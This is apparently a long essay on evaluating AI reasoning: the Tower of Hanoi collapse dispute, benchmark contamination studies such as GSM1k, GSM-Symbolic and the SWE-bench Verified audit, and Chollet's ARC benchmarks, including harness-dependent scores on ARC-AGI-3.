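Raju and Netrapalli tested their predicted curve on the Tower of Hanoi with ten discs, varying how many of the first moves the model had to write. They shuffled the discs' labels so that the model could not recite a memorised solution, and gave it a rule for which disc to move at each step. The rule is to write the move number in binary and count from the right to the first 1, whose position gives the disc's rank by size, starting from the smallest. Move 4 is 100 in binary, so the third-smallest disc moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 all did well on short lists of moves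 and collapsed on long ones, much as the curve predicts. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the models fail because errors accumulate, not because their reasoning breaks down.

The experiment shows that models can collapse on long lists even when they don't have to discover a method. The internal noise explanation is less certain, because a different assumption about how errors build up fitted the data about as well, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Every puzzle in the Hanoi test had ten discs, so the results can't explain why Claude failed earlier with twelve.

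### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models than those in the original dispute, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Sudoku. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped abruptly beyond a size that varied by type of puzzle. Writing more reasoning didn't reliably help.

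They argue that a model that truly reasons should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching. Their own discussion of the Tower of Hanoi undermines this, because they use the formula for compounding errors to explain why accuracy should collapse sharply as discs are added, and that formula makes no assumption about whether the solver reasons. Their results suggest that models released after early 2025 still collapse. Stronger models have appeared since, and how many discs they can handle is not yet known.

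### What remains of the claims

The critics were right that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible and that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and the Apple team dropped both kinds of puzzle. Lawsen's broader claim that limits on answer length explain the collapse is wrong, because the models made their first mistakes before reaching those limits. The tests support a narrower finding than the one that made headlines, which is that several leading models of 2025, working without tools, could not reliably write out the 255 moves for eight discs even though they could state the method.

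Whether this is a failure of reasoning depends partly on what "reasoning" means. Utsho and colleagues define it as producing a sequence of valid steps from start to goal, so for them any illegal move is a failure to reason. Chan objects to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. He says he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without a mistake and would write a program instead, as the models do when they can.

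Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is fair if the aim is to test unaided execution. But a student who explained the method correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake on the fortieth line would usually get most of the marks, while the models got none.

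Chan thinks the best evidence for the Apple team's view comes from the small river-crossing puzzles. With three pairs, models did much better when he used a common name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when he used actors and agents. Sometimes a model gave the correct final answer after its reasoning had failed, which suggests that it remembered the solution. The reworded Unpuzzles also point to memorisation. The failures with three pairs are also harder to blame on length, since the whole answer is 11 crossings.

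It is still unclear why models make errors more often on larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Researchers could test this by asking a model for only the first 100 moves of puzzles with eight, ten, twelve and fifteen discs, and forbidding it to abbreviate. If accuracy stayed the same across these puzzles, the length of the full answer would be the problem. If accuracy still fell as discs were added, neither answer length nor a constant error rate per move could explain the decline.

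## Does solving a hard problem show a general ability, or familiarity with it?

A model that remembers the answer to a river-crossing puzzle, an olympiad problem or a difficult programming task doesn't have to work it out. Models train on a large part of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks along with their answers. A correct answer to a hard question can therefore come from ability, memory or both.

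### Degrees of familiarity

In the earlier question, Mira needs 30 pencils, has 7 and buys packs of 12. The table shows four kinds of material a model might have trained on before answering it.

| Training material | Example | What a correct answer can still show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The item and its answer | The pencil question, followed by "2" | The model can recall the answer |
| A paraphrase | A baker needs 30 eggs, has 7 and buys boxes of 12 | It can recognise a known question in new words |
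| The same template with other numbers | Mira needs 50 pencils, has 8 and buys packs of 10 | It can apply a known method to new numbers |
| Many questions of the same kind | 10,000 school word problems | It can solve school word problems |

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items, their answers or close copies. Familiarity is broader and includes any advantage from training on similar material. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares a model that has seen 3 school mathematics questions with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may need to reason to solve the next question, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern, which the guide likens to muscle memory.

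People also learn mathematics by solving many similar questions. A student who has worked through 10,000 word problems is good at word problems, and practising this way isn't cheating. But the student's success doesn't show that they would do equally well on unfamiliar kinds of problems. If they had seen the exam paper in advance, a high mark wouldn't even show that they could solve other word problems.

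How much familiarity matters depends on what is being claimed about the model. A company that wants a model to sort invoices can train it on a million invoices and be happy with the result, but someone predicting whether models will make discoveries needs to know how they do on problems unlike any in their training.

### Does practice carry over?

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such practice helps. They call a training text a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve one is enough to solve the other, even if the wording differs. They wrote semantic duplicates for half the items of a benchmark, trained the open model Olmo 3 on them, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

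On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and by as much on the half without duplicates as on the half with them. The model had evidently learned something about this kind of question, not only the answers. But it did no better than before on TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization.

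The comparison with TrueDetective is weak because Olmo 3 scored only 28% on it before the extra training, and guessing gives about 24%. Puzzles that are far too hard for a model can stay too hard even if it has improved. The fairest comparison was between MBPP and HumanEval, two benchmarks of short programming tasks. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 7 points on unseen MBPP tasks and by 12 points on HumanEval, so in this case the model seems to have learned some programming. Training on exact copies mostly taught it answers, since accuracy rose by 17 points on the copied tasks, by only 2 on the other MBPP tasks, and not at all on HumanEval.

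In another experiment, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR items. Three models then scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than the same models trained without duplicates. The team based the number of duplicates per item on how often it had found them in Olmo 3's real training data. But it duplicated half of the benchmark, so 5% of the training examples resembled a single test, a share that real training data may never reach.

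These results mean that holding back some of a benchmark's items isn't enough to show a general ability, since a model can improve on those items by training on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that such a model may still be very useful if its training covers the tasks people give it.

### Looking for contamination

Before training, developers usually remove texts that share a long enough passage with a benchmark, such as 13 words in a row for GPT-3 or 50 characters for GPT-4. These filters miss most paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues searched part of Olmo 3's training data for texts similar in meaning to benchmark problems and had a language model check the matches. They found semantic duplicates of every MBPP task and of 76% of a set of problems from Codeforces. The best single filter they tried would have removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates and less than 0.3% of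 the MBPP ones. Some of these duplicates are little cause for concern. For example, one MBPP task is to flatten a nested list, a standard exercise that any large collection of Python code will contain.

Filtering can also miss exact copies. The makers of Olmo 3 had filtered their data, yet at least 49.5% of the test items in the logic benchmark ZebraLogic were in the model's reinforcement learning data. They have since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could discover it only because the makers publish their training data, which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini do not.

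Some benchmark makers put a canary string in their files, a long random sequence of characters that should occur nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the file. But somebody who copies a question into a forum post will usually leave the string out, and developers who don't search for the string won't remove the files that contain it.

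Researchers can also test for memorisation by asking a model for a part of an item that it shouldn't be able to work out from the rest, such as the exact wording of a wrong answer in a multiple-choice question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models guessed the missing option correctly much less often in newly generated questions than in existing benchmarks. They apparently still got some of the new ones right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has memorised the item. A model may also guess wrong on an item it has seen, because it can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

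A subtler method uses the probabilities that a model assigns to text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a test called CoDeC, which compares the model's confidence in an item with and without other items from the same dataset in the prompt. The extra items usually raise confidence if the data are new to the model, but if the model has memorised the data, they tend to disrupt its recall and lower confidence. The contamination score is the share of items for which confidence falls. Researchers can use this test only if the developer gives access to the probabilities.

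### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Until early 2026, SWE-bench Verified was a standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the project's code from before the repair, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from an older collection and discard the faulty ones.

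In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had only risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, requires a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

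The 59.4% applies only to the 138 audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a strong model had trouble with them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the figure to the whole benchmark. The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%.

Such faults make models look worse than they are, but they also drew OpenAI's attention to contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer who follows Django closely might remember that too, so the model may have known the software rather than the benchmark. Either way,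 it had information that it wasn't supposed to have for the task.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, along with 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details from memory. Another model rated how much each answer revealed, and OpenAI also checked whether GPT-5 had given the solution away.

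The published examples vary in strength as evidence of familiarity. Gemini reproduced details of a task's description and repair when given only the task's number, which is hard to explain unless it had seen them before. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word, but these were lines that the repair deleted. They were already in the project's public code, and Claude would also see them when attempting the task. GPT-5.2 produced the right repair, but it was given a hint that described the problem, and a good programmer might have guessed much of the repair from that.

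OpenAI concludes that all three models had seen some of the tasks and solutions, and that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for Gemini. To judge the second, we would need to know how many tasks each model remembers and how much that helps. The best clue is that GPT-5.2's 31 suspicious successes account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the best score had gained in six months. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

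### Fresh questions of the same kind

Anyone who can't search a model's training data can change the questions instead. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains that a model relying on memory may fail when a question is reworded, and may repeat the old answer after a small edit that changes the meaning. A model that works out its answers should cope with both changes. The Unpuzzles used the second kind of change, turning famous puzzles into trivial ones.

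A more thorough approach is to write a new set of questions. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that had been public since 2021. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from language models, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

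Comparing a model's scores on old and new problems is only fair if the new problems are no harder. Zhang and colleagues matched the new problems to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. When people had to pick the one new problem from a set of five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes, and 4.4 new ones in the same time.

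The worst-affected models scored 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, lost little or nothing. Models that were more likely to produce the text of GSM8K items also tended to lose more (rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that memorization caused part of the drop. But memorization explained only a small part of the scores, since Phi-2 lost 6 points and still solved over half of the new problems.

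Zhang and colleagues considered two reasons why the leading models' scores dropped so little. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have taken special care over the data for that model alone.

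### Old questions with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They made 50 versions of each question and tested 25 models. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell from 87% on the original questions to an average of 79.1% on the new versions. GPT-4o went from 95% to 94.9%, and o1-mini rose from 93% to 94.5%. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

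For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If the numbers in those happened to be slightly easy, every model would have benefited. The team's significance test also treated the score on the originals as exact, although a score on 100 questions can vary considerably by chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

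Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models with a method that allows for differences between the templates. Only eight models showed a significant change, though we would expect about one such result by chance with 20 models. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they allowed for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight. In five of the eight, it also disappeared under each of four other prompts.

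Długosz and colleagues think only two of the models, one of them Gemma 2 9B, relied purely on patterns from training. A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no drop in the other models, and all 20 were small open models from 2024 or earlier. But the study undermines the claim that GSM-Symbolic revealed a general inability to reason.

Mirzadeh and colleagues obtained much larger drops by adding an irrelevant remark to each question. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1% and o1-preview's to 77.4%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, but memory alone doesn't explain them, because the remark makes the question harder. Pupils also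 learn that the numbers in a school problem are usually there for a reason. To tell how much of the drop is specific to models, we would need to know how many people fall for the same remarks.

The choice of variants matters for newer models too. *GSM-SEM* (2026) tested models on new variants of GSM8K after applying a filter at several levels of strictness. Grok 3 lost 1.1 points without the filter, which could be chance, and 14 points with the strictest filter. Llama 4 Maverick lost 1.4 and 12.4 points. Quoting only one of these figures could make Grok 3 look either robust or badly dependent on its training. The larger drops may come from variants that are less familiar or from variants that are harder, and we can't tell which from the size of the drops alone.

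### Alice's brothers and sisters

If Alice has 3 brothers and 4 sisters, how many sisters does her brother have? He has 5, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave models this problem with several pairs of numbers, none above 7. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, so changing the numbers should not make the problem harder or easier.

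GPT-4 was right in almost every trial with one pair of numbers and wrong in almost every trial with another. With 60 trials for each pair, chance can't explain the difference. Someone who tried only one pair could have concluded either that GPT-4 had mastered the problem or that it couldn't solve it at all. Its 48% average over the four pairs hides this variation.

Nezhurina and colleagues also asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also one more than the number of sisters Alice has. The models did well on these questions whichever numbers were used, so they could evidently read the problem, add and recognise that Alice is a girl. They were unreliable at combining these steps by taking the brother's point of view.

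The problem became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month later, solved it with almost any numbers but did badly on a similar, unpublished problem about both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect contamination. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on examples of the original problem, it also solved the original and failed on the new version. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't show that it did.

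Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones, though many of their scores still varied widely. DeepSeek R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, but only 58.8% on a version of the Alice problem about friends. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94.3% on a set of competition problems and 0.3% on the friends problem. Even smaller models of the same kind scored 11% and 15% on the friends problem, so the 0.3% may have a special cause, such as a consistent misreading of the question.

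OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% on the harder versions, with only small fluctuations in their scores. Nezhurina and colleagues note that contamination can't be ruled out for these models. They are right, but if every failure counts as a deficit and every success as possible contamination, no result could count in a model's favour. Testing models on versions written after their release would avoid this problem. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety, and they did not test the leading models of 2026.

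### What a drop of a given size shows

Suppose that a model remembers a share m of a benchmark's items and solves a share a of the items it doesn't remember. If it is equally likely to remember easy and hard items, its score on the old benchmark is m + (1 − m)a. Its score on equally hard fresh items is a, so

drop = m(1 − a)

Memorising a benchmark item only raises a model's score if the model would otherwise get that item wrong. A model that scores 88% on old items and 80% on fresh ones would therefore have memorised 40% of the old items, while one that falls from 58% to 50% would have memorised only 16%. A model that solves 95% of fresh items can't drop by more than 5 points, even if it has memorised the whole benchmark.

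Leading models scored only slightly lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so they could solve new school math problems, which is what most people want to know from such a test. Their training data may still have included GSM8K problems.

Small drops can also be noise. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on two separate sets of 1,200 questions, its two scores will often differ by up to 3 points by chance. With 100 questions in each set, the difference can easily reach 11 points. Tests that reuse the same templates are more precise, because a hard template lowers both scores. A 2-point drop in one model therefore means little, but a similar drop across a whole family of models deserves attention if the fresh items are no harder.

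A larger drop means that the old score was too high and that the score on fresh items is the better estimate of what the model can do. It would show that the model has no ability only if the score fell to about the level of guessing, as GPT-4's did on recent Codeforces problems.

Today's strongest models would solve nearly all school problems, old or new, so a useful variation test for them needs questions they often get wrong. New competition problems can provide these. The Apple team did this by comparing results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, but AIME has only 30 questions a year, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points of the score.

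## Can a test be built on tasks no model has seen?

No model can have memorised the answer to a new competition problem, but it may have been trained on thousands of similar ones. François Chollet, then at Google, wanted a test that nobody could practise for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance by building in knowledge or adding training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about a chess program, because its programmers may have built in everything it needs to play well.

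### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilful is more intelligent.

Prior knowledge is what a system has before it starts to practise. Chollet wants tests to assume only knowledge that people are plausibly born with, and he takes his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. The list includes a basic grasp of small numbers and of space, and the expectations that objects hold together, that they don't vanish, and that some things pursue goals. Experience is the practice a system gets with a task. Outsiders can't measure it for models whose training data are secret.

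Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the practice. Let T be the shortest program that does as well as possible in practice, and S the shortest program that does well enough in the test. H(S) is the length of the shortest description of S, and H(S|T) is the length of the shortest description for somebody who already has T. Chollet defines the difficulty as

GD = H(S|T) / H(S)

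If S takes 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but only 100 bits given T, the difficulty is 0.1. The difficulty is zero if T, the program that did best during practice, also passes the test, and close to 1 if T is no help. There is no general method for finding the shortest description of something, and Chollet did not calculate the difficulty of his own benchmark. But the formula defines novelty relative to what the test-taker has practised, just as item difficulty is relative to a population.

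Chollet also requires the tasks to be new to the system's developers. Otherwise the developers can solve the tasks themselves and write the solutions into the program, as Thomas Evans did in the 1960s with a program that solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests.

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His demand for new tasks is worth taking seriously even if one rejects his definition, because new tasks would remove the advantage of practice.

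### One grid task

Chollet's benchmark is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, where "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence. It had 1,000 tasks, 200 of which he kept private. In each task, the test-taker sees about three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies the rule to a new grid. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells. The test-taker gets three tries to produce the whole output grid, and every cell must be correct.

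In one task, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Here is a simplified version with one-row grids, where 0 is an empty cell, 1 is blue and 2 is red.

| | Input | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First example | 2 2 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 2 2 1 |
| Second example | 1 0 0 2 0 0 | 1 2 0 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 2 2 2 0 1 | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "move red three cells to the right" or "move red until it touches blue". In the second example, red moves two cells to the left, which rules out the first rule. The answer to the test is therefore 0 0 2 2 2 1.

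The examples also fit the rule "three cells to the right if blue is on the right, two cells to the left if it is on the left". People don't consider this rule because they expect a moving object to continue until something stops it. ARC relies on this kind of prior knowledge, and a test-taker without it would have far too many rules to choose from.

### The first two versions

To check that people could solve the tasks, Chollet first gave them to three people with high IQs, and each task was solved by at least one of them. *H-ARC* (2024) did a better check by recruiting people online and having about ten of them try each public task. 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but not that they are easy. Even if only one person in four can solve a task, there is a 94% chance that at least one of ten people will.

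The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, scored about 20% on the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), entrants reached 53.5% in 2024 with systems that continued training during the test. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks and competitions. It credits OpenAI's o1 and o3 with the first real progress by language models, and reports that models without lengthy reasoning still did poorly in 2026.

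ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the grids but combined more rules and steps in each task. People take about 300 seconds per task on average, up from 30 in the first version. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the foundation tested candidate tasks on 407 paid members of the public, who solved 62% of the test grids they attempted. That figure is a better guide to typical human performance than the claim that people can solve every task, though it includes tasks that were left out of the benchmark.

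The best competition entry in 2025 scored 24% with a small model trained partly on artificial tasks. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. In 2019, Chollet criticised his own benchmark for only marking answers right or wrong, and suggested measuring how much feedback a test-taker needs to learn a task. ARC-AGI-3 does something similar by counting the player's actions.

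If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model needs a actions, its score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first three at human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%.

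Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them completed it. This is what the foundation means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by the people who completed that level, so it excludes everyone who failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at release, 0.50%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives it 0.25% under the original scoring, which compared models with the second-best of the ten players. The squared penalty makes scores lower than completion rates, but it can't explain a score this low. The foundation ends an attempt after about five times the human number of actions, so a model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score about 4%, and the models of March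 2026 must have failed almost everything beyond the opening levels.

Models improved quickly on ARC-AGI-3 after a slow start. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

All those scores come from the foundation's harness. With a different harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same hidden games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results.

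The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model's notes to itself are the only part of its thinking that it keeps between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker offers customers. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts of the record when the record gets too long.

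| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points. Memory mattered more than effort, since Astra with the better memory and reasoning effort set to "none" easily beat Astra with only its notes and maximum effort.

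TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had only the Standard harness. OpenAI had already complained about the 7.8%, and reported 38.3% for Sol with its own memory settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). That is nearly five times 7.8%, so the tripling in the title probably refers to a different set of games or runs.

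The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet as replying that harnesses made for the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair. He accepted that companies might then compete under different conditions, as long as they report their settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. The 99.9% result is better evidence of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game. The people in the foundation's tests could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a model that loses its reasoning after every move is at a disadvantage. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

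### How new are the hidden games?

A model can practise a test's format without seeing the hidden tasks. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent and solve new grid tasks, check the solutions by computer, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. During a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC assigns these colours to the numbers 3 and 6, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. Gemini had evidently learned the format, whether or not Google trained it on ARC deliberately.

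For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. It also tested whether its games were different enough from one another. For example, if two games would each need a 400-line program when solved separately, but one program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both, the games were probably too similar. This is a practical test related to Chollet's formula, but it only compares the games with one another, so a hidden game can pass and still resemble something in a model's training data.

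Scores on the public games poorly predict scores on the hidden ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes a system, built on a small open model, that scored around 60% in single runs through the public games. In the official competition, where entrants get one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet connection, it scored 16.53 on hidden games. The two scores weight the levels differently, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, 16.53 was far higher than the 1.21 scored by the winner of the competition's first milestone prize. Banwait also lists public scores near 100% that developers reported for their own systems. One of those systems used GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43% in the foundation's test.

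The foundation draws a similar lesson from an experiment in which it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on the game BP35. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that success with custom harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games. But TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with, so the experiment shows that a harness can carry over to an unseen game, though not reliably.

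Results on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, are the strongest reason to suspect that practice contributed to the recent scores. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on games of the same genre. Anthropic could have done such training, because it developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize instead attributes the scores to better logical reasoning.

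Both explanations could be right, since practice on many games can improve general skill at working out rules. A single unfamiliar game is also weak evidence of a decline. The improvement, whatever its cause, extended to hidden games whose mechanics differ from the public ones, so the developers had at most trained skill at a whole class of small puzzle games. That skill is broader than skill at a known game but narrower than skill at anything a person could learn.

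### Trouble seeing the grid

A task with new rules is a poor test of reasoning if models can't make out what is in the grid. In 2024, Mikel Bober-Irizar argued that this was a large part of the problem with ARC-AGI-1, because models failed more often as the grids got bigger, while size mattered much less to people. A model that receives the grid as text has to work out from a long row of numbers which cells lie above one another, whereas a person sees a red square at a glance.

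Each frame in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one public game in several forms. Given only numbers, the model used between 200 and 300 actions and never finished. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 actions, and with a scene description and the ability to write code as well, it needed 6. People need about 10. These differences are large, but they may not hold up because Banwait ran each version only once. The description and the code did more than make the picture clearer, so the cleanest comparison is between the numbers and the picture alone.

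*DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of unfamiliar text games, includes an experiment that imitates the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short strings of text instead of grids. The results suggest that visual perception accounts for part of the original games' difficulty. People also lost the efficiency advantage they have on the originals. However, the text versions do not copy the logic exactly, because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, so removing the grid also changed what the player had to work out.

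The foundation replies that perception is not what limits the models, because Opus 4.6 could solve TR87 with the right harness while receiving the same frames. This isn't convincing, because the Duke harness let the model write code to extract information from earlier frames, which may be just the help a model needs if it has trouble reading a grid. Astra's results are better evidence, because its harness added memory rather than a clearer view of the board, and it solved nearly everything. Perception may well have held back earlier models, but the format doesn't make the games unreadable.

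### Is the score just expensive search?

A program that tries enough possibilities can solve some puzzles without understanding them, as the winner of the 2020 competition showed. The two best entries in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 also relied on exploring as many actions as they could, and the first-place system scored 12.58%. The squared penalty discourages trying so many actions, but a model can still consider thousands of plans before it makes a move without lowering its score.

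Astra's run over 55 games at maximum effort in the Standard harness cost about $475 per game, and its best run with the Provider Adapter cost about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid human participants roughly $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The foundation publishes the cost next to each score because it considers solving problems efficiently to be part of intelligence.

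The costs in the Astra table don't suggest that the company got its score simply by using more computation. In the Standard harness, the highest-scoring run was also the cheapest, and adding memory raised the score and lowered the cost at every setting. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, Astra wrote its own search programs for individual games, but it first had to work out the rules that the programs needed. This is legitimate by Chollet's definition, which is based on how much experience of the game the model needs. Price would also matter to somebody choosing between a model and a person for a job, and people were still more than 20 times cheaper.

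### What other designs give up

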